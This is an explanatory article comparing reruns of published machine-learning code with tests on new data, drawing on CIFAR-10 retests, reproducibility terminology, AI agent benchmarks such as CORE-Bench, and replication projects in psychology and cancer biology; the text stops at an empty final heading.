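# Rerunning code versus collecting new data: two kinds of reproducibility in machine learning

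## What it means to reproduce a classifier's result

Many machine learning papers report the accuracy of a classifier, a trained model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Accuracy is the percentage of inputs the classifier assigns correctly. Other researchers use these results to choose methods, so it matters whether the results can be reproduced. One way to check is to run the published code again on the same data, and another is to collect new data and measure the classifier's accuracy on that. A rerun may reproduce the published accuracy to the last decimal place even when the accuracy on new data differs by several percentage points.

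CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplane, cat, frog and truck. Its creators divided it into a training set of 50,000 images, from which a model learns, and a test set of 10,000, used only to measure accuracy. One version of VGG, a widely used neural-network design, classifies 93.0% of the test images correctly.

One way to check the result is to download the code for that network and run it on the same 10,000 images to see whether it gets 93.0% right again. Another is to collect photographs of airplanes, cats and so on that no researcher has used before, and see whether the network gets about 93% of those right. Passing the first check is little evidence that the network would pass the second. The original test images might have been easy, or the network's designers might have kept the settings that did well on exactly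 those images. In either case, a rerun would return 93.0% every time without revealing that the network does worse on new photographs.

The question about new images concerns a quantity that no one can observe directly. The standard theory posits a distribution, written D, from which all examples come, each one an image x with its correct label y. Population accuracy is the probability that the classifier f gives the right label to an example drawn at random from D:

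A(D) = Pr( f(x) = y ), with (x, y) drawn from D

Accuracy on a test set S, written A(S), is the fraction of examples in S that the classifier labels correctly, such as 9,300 out of 10,000. If the test set is large and the classifier does not depend on it, A(S) is a good estimate of A(D), the accuracy on the distribution D from which S was drawn. Researchers who try twenty settings, look at the test accuracy of each and publish the best have made their classifier depend on the test set, even if they never trained on a test image.

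In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) distinguished computational reproducibility from statistical reproducibility. They observed that reproducibility efforts in machine learning usually concern the computational kind, which means running published code on the same test data. They tested statistical reproducibility by running 30 classifiers on a new test set of about 2,000 images, which they had built to resemble the old one, and compared this to repeating a study in medicine or psychology with new participants.

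Testing a classifier on new images is much like repeating a psychology study with new participants. A psychologist's finding is supposed to apply to people in general, not just to the forty students who signed up. Recomputing the averages from the original spreadsheet will catch an arithmetic mistake, but only another forty students can show whether the effect was peculiar to the first group. The classifier has an advantage over the psychological hypothesis because its code was public before the new test set existed. Recht and colleagues therefore called such classifiers "essentially pre-registered", after the practice of filing a study plan before collecting data. The comparison works less well for the population being sampled, because nobody can precisely define the distribution behind CIFAR-10, which came from search-engine results and the judgement of paid student labellers, and so nobody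 can easily draw from it again.

### Rival vocabularies

Other fields have had these two ideas for decades but never agreed on what to call them. In *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, Plesser (2018) traces one usage to the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who in the early 1990s wanted published computations to come with everything needed to run them. For Claerbout, reproducing a result meant running the same software on the same input and getting the same output, a task that "a clerk can do". Analytical chemists had long used "reproducibility" for something harder. Their textbooks define repeatability as the agreement among measurements that one person makes in quick succession with the same glassware, and reproducibility as the agreement among measurements made by different staff in different laboratories.

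The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results somebody has checked. In 2016 it took its definitions from the measurement sciences. A result was "replicated" if an independent group obtained it with the original author's artifacts (code, data, scripts), and "reproduced" if the group developed its own artifacts. Computational scientists, economists, social scientists and clinical researchers used the two words the other way round. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records that ACM's publications board swapped the two definitions on the advice of a standards body. Badges issued up to 14 May 2020 keep their old wording, so a paper with a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 passed the check that now earns "Results Reproduced".

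The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report that the US Congress requested, is the best reference point for most readers. Its committee drew on a review by Barba, *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018), which identified three usages: some fields treat "reproducibility" and "replicability" as synonyms, some use "reproducibility" for reusing the original data and code, and some use it for working with new data. The committee chose the second usage, defining reproducibility as "obtaining consistent results using the same input data", code, methods and conditions of analysis, and it treats "computational reproducibility" as a synonym. It defined replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question with their own data, and generalizability as the extent to which results carry over to other contexts or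 populations.

The National Academies committee also set different standards of success for the two. Recomputed results should in many cases match the originals almost bit for bit. Agreement between studies with separate data is a matter of degree and depends on how much uncertainty there is in the system under study.

Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, tried to avoid the dispute over terms by using "reproducibility" throughout and distinguishing three kinds. As Plesser describes them, methods reproducibility means giving enough detail about procedures and data for others to repeat them exactly. Results reproducibility means getting the same results from an independent study that follows the original procedures as closely as possible. Inferential reproducibility means drawing the same conclusions from either a new study or a reanalysis of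 the old one. This last kind is useful for classifiers. If one network scores 93% and another 96%, and both score several points lower on new images but the second stays ahead, the conclusion that the second is better has been reproduced even though the scores have not.

| Usage | Original code and data | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Recht and colleagues | Computational reproducibility | Statistical reproducibility (new data) |
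| National Academies | Reproducibility | Replicability (new data) |
| Goodman and colleagues | Methods reproducibility | Results reproducibility (new, closely matched study) |
| ACM, 2016 to May 2020 | Replicability | Reproducibility (new artifacts) |
| ACM, since May 2020 | Reproducibility | Replicability (new artifacts) |

The ACM's and the National Academies' definitions differ in a way that the brackets in the right-hand column don't show. Under the ACM's wording, a team could write its own VGG network from the published description, test it on the original 10,000 images and report a replication. The National Academies would not count this as a replication, because the team collected no new data. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a reproducibility programme at the NeurIPS conference, sorts studies by whether the data and the analysis are the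 same or different. Using the same data with a different analysis, as in this case, tests whether work is "robust", while using different data with the same analysis tests whether it is "replicable".

The adjective "statistical" also has no settled meaning. In a 2014 essay for the website Edge, Victoria Stodden distinguished empirical, computational and statistical reproducibility, and used the last term for the reliability of statistical inferences. In *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019) asked that a study meet standards of technical, statistical and conceptual replicability. They used "statistical" narrowly, to mean that a result should hold up under changes that should not matter, such as a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training) or a different division of the existing data into training and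 test sets. A researcher can check this without collecting new data. Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos (2022), in *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging*, adopted the term but broadened it. They include new seeds and new splits, but their leading example is a fresh sample of patients from the same population, or from one with the same characteristics. They place patients from different hospitals with a different social make-up under "conceptual" reproducibility, and concede that the boundary is fuzzy.

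For Recht and colleagues, reproducing a result meant testing on new examples from as nearly the same source as possible, which is the demanding part of Colliot's definition. Learning theory has a different definition. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) calls a training algorithm replicable if, for most random seeds, running it on two fresh samples from one population produces the same result. The result here is the algorithm's output rather than a published percentage, so two training runs could both give networks that score 93% and still not match, because the networks disagree about particular images.

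Researchers use the same labels for different kinds of work, which makes it hard to say how often anyone does a new-data study. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 that described themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and found eight different subjects among them. Only 4.0% dealt mainly with what the reviewers call adaptability, whether the original code gives similar results on new or different data. That figure probably undercounts new-data studies, because the reviewers' "replicability" category, at 15.8%, includes work with new code, new data or both, and they discuss the rebuilding of old datasets under a separate heading, label and data quality. Still, the largest category, at 19.8%, was methods for choosing between models.

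Some studies still don't fit neatly into either category. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) uses the original code and data on different machines, and places this work somewhere between reproducibility and replicability. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) finds that repeat studies of commercial language models fit neither ACM definition, partly because the models change between the first study and the second.

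### Three reasons for a changed score

When a classifier scores differently on new data, the name for the exercise matters less than the reason for the change. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the change into three parts. Write S for the original test set and D for the distribution behind it, and S′ and D′ for the new test set and the distribution behind that. Then the accuracy drop is

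A(S) − A(S′) = ( A(S) − A(D) ) + ( A(D) − A(D′) ) + ( A(D′) − A(S′) )

The middle terms cancel, so the equation is true whatever the numbers are. (The original uses error rates, which reverses every sign.) The equation is useful because each bracket has a different cause.

The first bracket, the adaptivity gap, measures how far the original test accuracy overstates population accuracy because people chose or tuned models by looking at the test set S. A designer who keeps whichever setting scores best on S will keep some that help only on the particular images in S. The gap also includes chance variation from the original draw of S, so it would rarely be exactly zero even for a classifier whose designers had never looked at S.

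The second bracket is the distribution gap, the difference between the classifier's accuracy on the two populations. This gap is not due to chance. If the new team accepts blurrier photographs than the original team did, D′ is harder to classify than D, and collecting more images in the same way would not close the gap. The gap can arise even when the new team follows the original instructions closely, because building a dataset involves many small decisions that no one wrote down.

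The third bracket is the sampling gap, which Recht and colleagues call the generalization gap. The new test set is a finite sample from D′, so it may by chance be slightly easier or harder than D′ as a whole. This is the only part of the drop whose likely size a researcher can calculate in advance, using a confidence interval.

If a classifier labels 1,800 of 2,000 new images correctly, or 90%, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the whole population is 88.6% to 91.3%, according to Recht and colleagues. If the true accuracy were at the lower end, a score of 1,800 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, a score of 1,800 or less would be equally rare. If many teams each drew 2,000 images from the same population and calculated an interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. A rule of thumb, 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1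 / 2,000), gives nearly the same width, 1.3 percentage points either side of 90%. Because this width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, halving it takes four times as many images.

The VGG network scored 93.0% on the original 10,000 images, with an interval from 92.5% to 93.5%, and 84.9% on the roughly 2,000 new ones, with an interval from 83.2% to 86.4%. The intervals are so far apart that chance alone is not a plausible explanation for the 8.1-point drop. But they don't show whether the adaptivity gap or the distribution gap is responsible. If the population accuracies behind the old and new test sets were 92.8% and 85.0%, the drop would consist of 0.2 points of adaptivity, 7.8 of distribution and 0.1 of sampling, mostly because the new images are harder. If they were 85.5% and 85.0%, it would consist of 7.5, 0.5 and 0.1 points, mostly because years of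 reusing the original test set had inflated scores on it. Both possibilities match the two measured scores exactly.

One classifier and one new test set aren't enough to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. The cleanest solution is to eliminate the distribution gap. If the creators of a dataset had split their collection at random and kept one part hidden for several years, D and D′ would be identical, and any drop beyond chance would come from adaptivity. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden part for CIFAR-10 or for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, so they compared many classifiers of different ages, assuming that later ones had been tuned more on the same test set. If tuning caused the drop, later classifiers should do little or no better than earlier ones on the new images. This comparison depends on that assumption, and it shows only a trend across models,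 whereas a hidden test set would measure adaptivity directly. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) applies the same equation to SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, using several new test sets from different sources so that each gap can be measured.

| Study design | Which gaps it can isolate |
|---|---|
| Published code rerun on the same test set | None; a mismatch points to the code, the settings or randomness in training |
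| Test set rebuilt by the original procedure, one classifier | Sampling gap bounded by the confidence interval; adaptivity and distribution gaps stay mixed |
| Rebuilt test set, many classifiers of different ages | As above, with indirect evidence on adaptivity from the trend across models |
| Test data held back at random from the original collection | Adaptivity gap, to within chance; the distribution gap is zero |
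| Controlled experiment on reuse of one test set | Adaptivity gap, under the conditions of the experiment |
| Several new test sets, from the original source and from others | Adaptivity gap from the original source; distribution gap from the comparison with the others |
| New patients, places or media only | Mostly distribution gap, with any adaptivity gap mixed in |

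## Rerunning published code on the same data

The quicker way to rerun a classifier's published result is to download the trained network, give it the original test images and count how many it labels correctly. The slower way is to retrain the network on the original training images and then test it. Authors don't always release enough for retraining. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, list three common situations: no code at all, a trained model with only the code for testing it, and code for both training and testing. In the second, an outsider can confirm the score but can hardly find out what data or training schedule produced the model.

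In *REFORMS*, a checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) ask authors to provide a permanent link to the dataset, the exact version of the code, a description of the computers, a file of instructions, and a script that produces every result in the paper. The exact version of the code matters because programmers keep changing both their code and the libraries it depends on.

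### Why identical code can give different numbers

Training involves random choices, including the network's starting weights and the order of the images. Two runs with different seeds therefore produce different networks, and one might score 93.0% and the other 92.6%.

Fixing the seed removes much of this variation but not all. Computers round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts that it computes in parallel, and it may combine them in a different order on each run. The differences are tiny at first, but each training step builds on the one before, so after many thousands of steps two runs can produce noticeably different networks.

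*A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (Raff and Farris, 2022) cites measurements of how much software and hardware can change results. Pham and colleagues found in 2020 that widely used libraries could cause 10% variation in results even on the same hardware. Zhuang and colleagues reported in 2021 that moving a model to a different software package or processor could leave results agreeing to only about one significant figure. Results vary much less when testing a trained network, because rounding can change an image's predicted label only if two classes are almost tied.

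Someone who retrains a network and gets 92.4% instead of 93.0% needs to know how much the score normally varies. Many authors don't report this. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, by Joelle Pineau and colleagues, reports that the NeurIPS conference asked everyone who submitted a paper in 2019 whether their results had clearly defined error bars. For 36% of submissions, the answer was that error bars did not apply.

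### How often do reruns succeed?

No survey gives a single success rate for machine learning, and the most quoted figures measure different things.

In *State of the Art*, Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) examined 400 papers published between 2013 and 2016 at two leading AI conferences, IJCAI and AAAI. They checked the 325 that reported experiments for 16 items, including shared test data, source code and hardware specifications. No paper had all 16. On average, the papers documented 24% of what the researchers thought necessary to rerun the original experiment, and 26% of the smaller set of items describing the method alone. Later papers quote the second figure as a reproducibility rate of 26%, but Gundersen and Kjensmo did not try to rerun anything. Their scoring was also strict about wording. A paper got credit for its research question or hypothesis only if it explicitly labelled it as one,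 even though a person can rerun code without knowing the hypothesis.

For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement the methods of 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, from their descriptions, without using the authors' code. He excluded any paper whose code he had seen before his own attempt succeeded. An attempt counted as a success if it confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims, and the results didn't have to match exactly. For example, a 300-fold speed-up was close enough to a reported 700-fold one. Raff succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. The publication year made no detectable difference, which counts against the view that the problem is recent.

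The best predictor of success was readability, which Raff measured by how many times he had to read a paper before he could write a nearly complete implementation. Pineau and colleagues report a success rate of 85% when the authors helped and 4% when they did not answer, though they add that authors who expected their results to hold up may have been more willing to help. Whether the authors had released code made no significant difference, but Raff never ran the code. His result therefore suggests that authors who share code don't write noticeably clearer papers, and it doesn't show how often the code works.

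In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) selected 30 of the most cited empirical AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, then set aside eight that needed data or hardware they could not realistically get. They spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22, without contacting its authors. They used the original code where it existed and wrote their own where it did not. They fully reproduced six papers and partly reproduced five. They reproduced at least part of six of the seven papers with both code and data available (86%), compared with five of the fifteen with only data (33%).

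The sample is small, and highly cited papers probably have better-maintained code than most. Several of the data-only attempts also ran out of time, so some might have succeeded with another week. But the gap is large. Messy or poorly documented code was a minor obstacle as long as the code was available. Unclear data was a much bigger obstacle, and the problem most closely associated with failure was a dataset whose online version did not match the paper's description.

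### Checklists, challenges and code policies

In 2019, NeurIPS tried to improve reproducibility by asking authors to submit code with accepted papers, without requiring it. It also made every author fill in a reproducibility checklist and invited volunteers, many of them students on university courses, to try to reproduce accepted papers. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4%. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Volunteers signed up for 173 papers, and reviewers assessed 84 of their reports. Pineau and colleagues declined to turn the reports into an overall score because most described mixed results rather than a clear pass or fail. They also reported having no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the quality of papers.

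The rise in code sharing has not lasted. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted public code for papers accepted between 2021 and 2025 at five large conferences on machine learning and computer vision, NeurIPS among them. The share fell at all five in 2025, and at two of them the decline had begun in 2023. This happened even though papers on topics that call for experiments made up a growing part of the total, and even though papers with code had on average more than twice as many citations as papers without it. (Good papers may simply be more likely to come with code, so the citations don't prove that sharing pays.) 

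Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that conferences will ever make everyone release code. As a fallback, they propose that authors submit their training logs, their model's raw predictions and the script that computes the score. In a trial, five experienced reviewers took about five minutes to check a short script and between 45 minutes and an hour to check a long one. Reviewers could catch a wrongly computed accuracy this way, but not forged predictions.

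### AI agents that rerun papers

The labour involved used to be a good reason not to rerun a paper's code, but it is a much weaker one now that AI agents (language models that can run commands and edit files) can do much of the work. Several benchmarks measure how well they do it. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) compares its benchmark with three earlier ones, CORE-Bench, PaperBench and REPRO-Bench. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses astrophysics papers.

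| Benchmark | Material | What the agent receives | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | 90 papers in computer science, biology and medicine, and social science | Original code and data | Install and run the code, then answer questions about the results |
| PaperBench | 20 machine learning papers from 2024 | The paper | Write the code from scratch and obtain the results |
| REPRO-Bench | 112 papers in social science | The paper, with its original code and data | Judge how far the findings reproduce, on a four-level scale |
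| ReplicationBench | 20 astrophysics papers | The paper, with key results removed, and the data | Write the analysis and obtain the results |
| ReplicatorBench | 39 claims from social and behavioural science | The paper and one claim | Find new data, test the claim on it and judge whether it holds |

CORE-Bench comes closest to a plain rerun, and agents have essentially solved it. When it launched, the best agent got about 20% of the tasks right. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of its creators, announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 78% under automatic grading and 95% after the team corrected the grading by hand. The same model had scored only 42% with the team's own agent software instead of Anthropic's. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists the winning run's cost as about $87 for the whole set of tasks.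 The group has since stopped adding new models to its leaderboards, according to its *SciCode Leaderboard* page, so the 95% result comes from a model that is about a year old.

Some of the grading errors came from the variation described above. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a range calculated from those runs. When the three runs agreed exactly, the range was a single number, and the grader rejected correct answers that differed only by rounding.

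The benchmark's creators chose papers whose code ran in under 45 minutes, checked by hand that the results reproduced, and asked about only some of the results in each, so the 95% doesn't mean that an agent could rerun 95% of published papers. Because every paper in the set reproduces, the benchmark also doesn't test whether an agent would notice one that didn't.

Scores on the harder benchmarks come from older models and are probably out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the seven models that Ye and colleagues tested in 2025, averaging 22%. Nguyen and colleagues, who tested no model newer than GPT-5, found that agents were good at designing and running an analysis but struggled to find new data for it. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model to reanalyse published social science studies.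 The model reached the original conclusion in 80% of the 169 studies for which it produced an estimate.

### When the model no longer exists

An agent can't rerun a study if the data or model it needs is no longer available. Kapoor's team had to drop one CORE-Bench task because the paper's code downloaded its data from a web address that no longer worked. Someone who has kept a copy of the data can fix that. The problem is worse when a study relies on a commercial language model, because the model runs on the company's own computers and outsiders can't keep a copy. Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2023 that companies could change such models without adequate notice.

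In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) tried to rerun three benchmarks for mental-health support chatbots, in which language models grade other models' replies for qualities such as empathy and safety. Two could still be rerun, and on one of those, MentalBench, the original grader gave the original chatbots nearly identical scores to before. The third, MentalChat16K, could not be rerun because the companies had withdrawn the commercial models that did the grading.

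Sprigler and colleagues substituted newer models from the same companies and had them grade the same replies. The new graders gave lower marks on almost every measure, with the largest falls in empathy and active listening. Nobody can now check whether the old graders would have given the published marks on a second run. The lower marks don't show that the published ones were wrong, because they came from different graders.

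### What a perfect rerun cannot detect

Even when the code, data and model are all available and the code runs without errors, the published accuracy can be too high.

Suppose a researcher trains twenty versions of a network with slightly different settings, and every version has a population accuracy of exactly 90%. On a test set of 1,000 images, their scores will vary by chance around 900 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the twenty will on average get about 918 right. (Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.) The researcher publishes the best version as a 91.8% classifier, along with its code, weights and seed.

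Anyone who runs the published code on the same 1,000 images will get 918 right again, but on 1,000 new images from the same population it would get about 900. The code contains only the winning settings, so reading it doesn't reveal that nineteen others were tried. Retraining with new seeds helps a little, because it removes any luck that came from the original seed. But if the winning settings happen to suit those 1,000 images, they will tend to do so again after retraining.

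### Are reruns worth the trouble?

In *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, the Canadian computer scientist Chris Drummond (2009) argued that rerunning published code on the same data shows little. He used "replicability" for exact reruns and reserved "reproducibility" for getting the same result from a different experiment. His main example is the speed of light. In 1671 Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and concluded that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred explanations that involved Jupiter's own orbit and moons. Bradley's work on small shifts in the apparent positions of stars, which had nothing to do with Jupiter, convinced most of them more than fifty years later. Repeating Rømer's observations exactly would not have ruled out the rival explanations. Drummond concluded that the more a second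 experiment differs from the first, the more it can show, and that an exact rerun is the weakest test, useful at best for catching fraud. He didn't think fraud was common enough to justify the work of packaging everyone's code.

Raff and Farris argue that shared code can do harm. Their main example is word2vec, an influential 2013 method for representing words as lists of numbers. Its authors released code, which other researchers used or translated into other programming languages. For six years, nobody publicly documented that the code followed a different procedure from the one in the paper. Raff and Farris argue that without the code, people would have tried to build word2vec from the paper, failed, and pressed its authors for a correct description. They support voluntary sharing but don't want conferences to require it, because authors who can point to their code have less reason to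 explain their method properly.

This argument depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and Raff and Farris admit that they don't know how to test it experimentally. The word2vec case can also support the opposite conclusion, since nobody could have compared the paper with the code if the code had stayed private. Gundersen and colleagues found that six of seven papers reproduced with shared code and only five of fifteen without it. This seems to favor sharing code, but it doesn't settle the question, because Raff and Farris could answer that the ten that failed without it were badly described, and that code would have hidden this.

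Drummond's claim that reruns catch little besides fraud is harder to defend. Gundersen and colleagues found several kinds of honest mistakes, including an error in an article and settings posted online that differed from those used in the experiment. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe code that trains on the test data, authors who stop training when the test score peaks, and evaluations that leave out difficult examples. Rerunning the code alone would reproduce most of these faults along with the score, but a person who has the code can read it and find some of them. Pineau and colleagues make a similar point in reply to the objection that sharing code spreads its mistakes. They argue that checking a result with the code in hand is far easier than producing it from nothing.

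Researchers can still miss some faults after rerunning the code and reading it. Raff and colleagues discuss metric learning, the training of networks to judge how similar two things are. Papers in that field had compared new methods with old ones while also changing other parts of the network. These unfair comparisons made the gains look misleadingly large, even if every number was correct.

Drummond was right that a rerun is weak evidence that a classifier works. A test on new data is stronger evidence, but it depends on a successful rerun. Recht and colleagues found that the VGG network scored 84.9% on their new images, and they could interpret that figure because the same network, run the same way, scored 93.0% on the old ones. Resizing the images wrongly or loading the wrong weights would also have lowered accuracy on the new images, and only the score on the old test set could have revealed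 the mistake.

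## How psychology and medicine repeat studies with new participants

In 2026 a single project, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), measured both kinds of reproducibility in the social sciences. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded it. The project covered papers that 62 journals published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from psychology and health to economics and criminology. About 865 researchers took part, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

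### One literature, checked both ways

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, did the same-data half. They looked for the data behind 600 papers, first online and then by emailing the authors, and got them for 146 (24.3%). For some of the rest they could rebuild the dataset from its original sources. Analysts tested 145 papers in all. In 52.6% of them the numbers matched exactly, and 72.1% came at least close, meaning that effects were within 15% of the published ones and p-values within 0.05. (The Center for Open Science gives slightly different figures, 54% and 74% of 143 papers.)

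Success depended heavily on what the authors had shared. With both data and code, 75.0% of papers reproduced exactly, compared with 43.2% with data alone and 11.0% with a rebuilt dataset. Counting papers with no available data as failures lowers the share that reproduced at least approximately from 72% to 17.5%. The lower figure better indicates how many results an outsider can verify, while the higher one better indicates how accurately authors report their results.

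In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers on data that the original studies had not used. They collected new data for 98 of the papers and found existing data for the other 66. An attempt succeeded if it gave a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. By the usual convention, an effect is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. By this standard, 49.3% of the papers replicated. About 40% showed no significant effect, and nearly 10% showed a significant effect that went against the original.

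The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median Pearson's r of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the original studies, among the results that Tyner and colleagues could convert to this measure. Pearson's r is a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. If half the people in a trial get a treatment and half of all the participants recover, an r of 0.25 means that 62.5% of the treated people and 37.5% of the others recovered. An r of 0.10 means 55% and 45%. The median replication had 545 participants or other units, compared with 206 in the original, and a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the published size, so small samples don't explain the drop.

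The 72.1% for reruns and the 49.3% for new data come from different sets of papers, so the gap between them doesn't show that about a quarter of findings survive a rerun but fail on new data. Both teams began with random samples from the same journals, then lost most of those papers for different reasons. Miske and colleagues needed data, which political scientists and economists were much more likely to share. Tyner and colleagues needed a team with the skills and money to run each study. As a result, psychology supplied 35% of the new-data papers but only 19% of the same-data ones, while political science supplied 9% of the new-data papers and 29% of the same-data ones.

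A field can also do well on one check and badly on the other. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, by Abatayo and colleagues, education scored highest of six fields on new data (63%) and lowest on the same data (25%), though both figures come from only a handful of papers. Economics scored lowest on new data (43%) and near the top on the same data (70%).

### Thirteen definitions of success

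Statistical significance is only one way to decide whether a study replicated. Tyner and colleagues used thirteen, applying each to as many papers as its assumptions allowed, and found replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

| Criterion | The replication succeeds if... | Papers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | old and new results together give a significant effect | 75% |
| Small telescopes | the new effect is not clearly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 69% |
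| Bayesian meta-analysis | old and new results together give at least moderate evidence of an effect | 59% |
| Prediction interval | the new effect is in the range the original predicts, allowing for chance in both studies | 51% |
| Subjective interpretation | the researchers judge that it succeeded | 51% |
| Replication Bayes factor | the new data fit the original effect better than no effect | 50% |
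| Significance and pattern | the new effect is significant and has the original pattern | 49% |
| Sceptical p-value | the new data would persuade someone who had doubted the original | 49% |
| Correspondence test | the two effects are equal, or differ only trivially | 45% |
| Sum of p-values | the two p-values add up to less than 0.07 | 42% |
| Original confidence interval | the new effect is inside the original's 95% interval | 39% |
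| Bayes factor | the new data favour an effect over no effect by more than 10 to 1 | 35% |
| Replication confidence interval | the original effect is inside the new study's 95% interval | 29% |

The top criterion is generous because it counts the original result as evidence, and every original result was positive. The bottom one is strict because a large replication has a narrow interval, so a somewhat exaggerated original estimate will fall outside it even if the effect is real. A replication that finds a much stronger effect than the original also fails this criterion.

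The choice of criterion matters just as much for a classifier. The VGG network from the first section scored 93.0% on the old CIFAR-10 test set and 84.9% on the new one. Guessing among ten equally common classes would score 10%, so the result easily replicates by a significance test against chance. It fails the last criterion in the table because the new interval, 83.2% to 86.4%, excludes the original score of 93.0%.

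### Earlier projects in psychology and cancer research

SCORE's results resemble those of an earlier project. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect size (r) fell from 0.403 to 0.197. Studies with larger original effects still tended to show larger effects when repeated, with a rank correlation of 0.51 (1 would mean that the order was unchanged).

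The strength of the original evidence best predicted whether a finding replicated. Nearly two thirds of the findings with an original p-value below 0.001 replicated, compared with two of the eleven whose p-value was above 0.04. The expertise of the people repeating the study made little difference.

In medical research, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology repeated laboratory experiments on cells and mice, not trials on patients. Such work still matters to patients. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) describes an institute that retested more than 100 drugs for the nerve disease ALS that earlier research had found effective in mice. None worked in the institute's own mice, and eight had already failed in clinical trials involving thousands of people.

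The cancer project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers but completed 50, from 23 papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. No paper described any of the 193 experiments fully enough for another laboratory to repeat it without asking the authors, and for 32% of the experiments the authors gave no help or didn't reply. Where the original experiment had found a positive effect, the median effect in the repeat was 85% smaller, and 43% of the effects were statistically significant in the original direction.

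### Were the failed replications faithful?

A replication can fail because the original finding was wrong or because the second team used different participants or procedures. In the terms used for classifiers, such differences create a distribution gap. Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) argued in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* that these differences explained many of the failures in the 2015 psychology project. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Another mailed a charity appeal to Koreans, and its replication sent 771,408 emails to people around the world.

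Before collecting any data, the project had asked the original authors whether they approved of the plan to repeat their study. The replications succeeded 59.7% of the time when the original authors had approved, compared with 15.4% when they had not. This was the main statistical evidence for Gilbert and colleagues' conclusion that the unfaithful replications had biased the project towards failure.

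The project's members replied in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016). Of the six replications Gilbert and colleagues had called unfaithful, three used changes that the original authors had recommended or endorsed, and a fourth had succeeded. Many plans were counted as "unendorsed" because the original authors never answered. Authors who doubted their finding might also have been slower to approve a plan to test it, which would produce the same gap between the success rates of endorsed plans (59.7%) and unendorsed ones (15.4%) even if every replication was faithful. The project's ratings of how closely each replication resembled the original had almost no correlation with success.

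Anderson and colleagues suggested settling the matter by revising the disputed plans and running the studies again. *Many Labs 5* (2020) did this for ten replications whose designs the original authors had objected to, and experts reviewed the new plans before anyone collected data. Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues report a median r of 0.05 with the revised plans and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Ten studies are too few to rule out poor design as the cause of other failed replications, but in these ten, revising the disputed designs made almost no difference.

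### Why effects shrink when somebody repeats them

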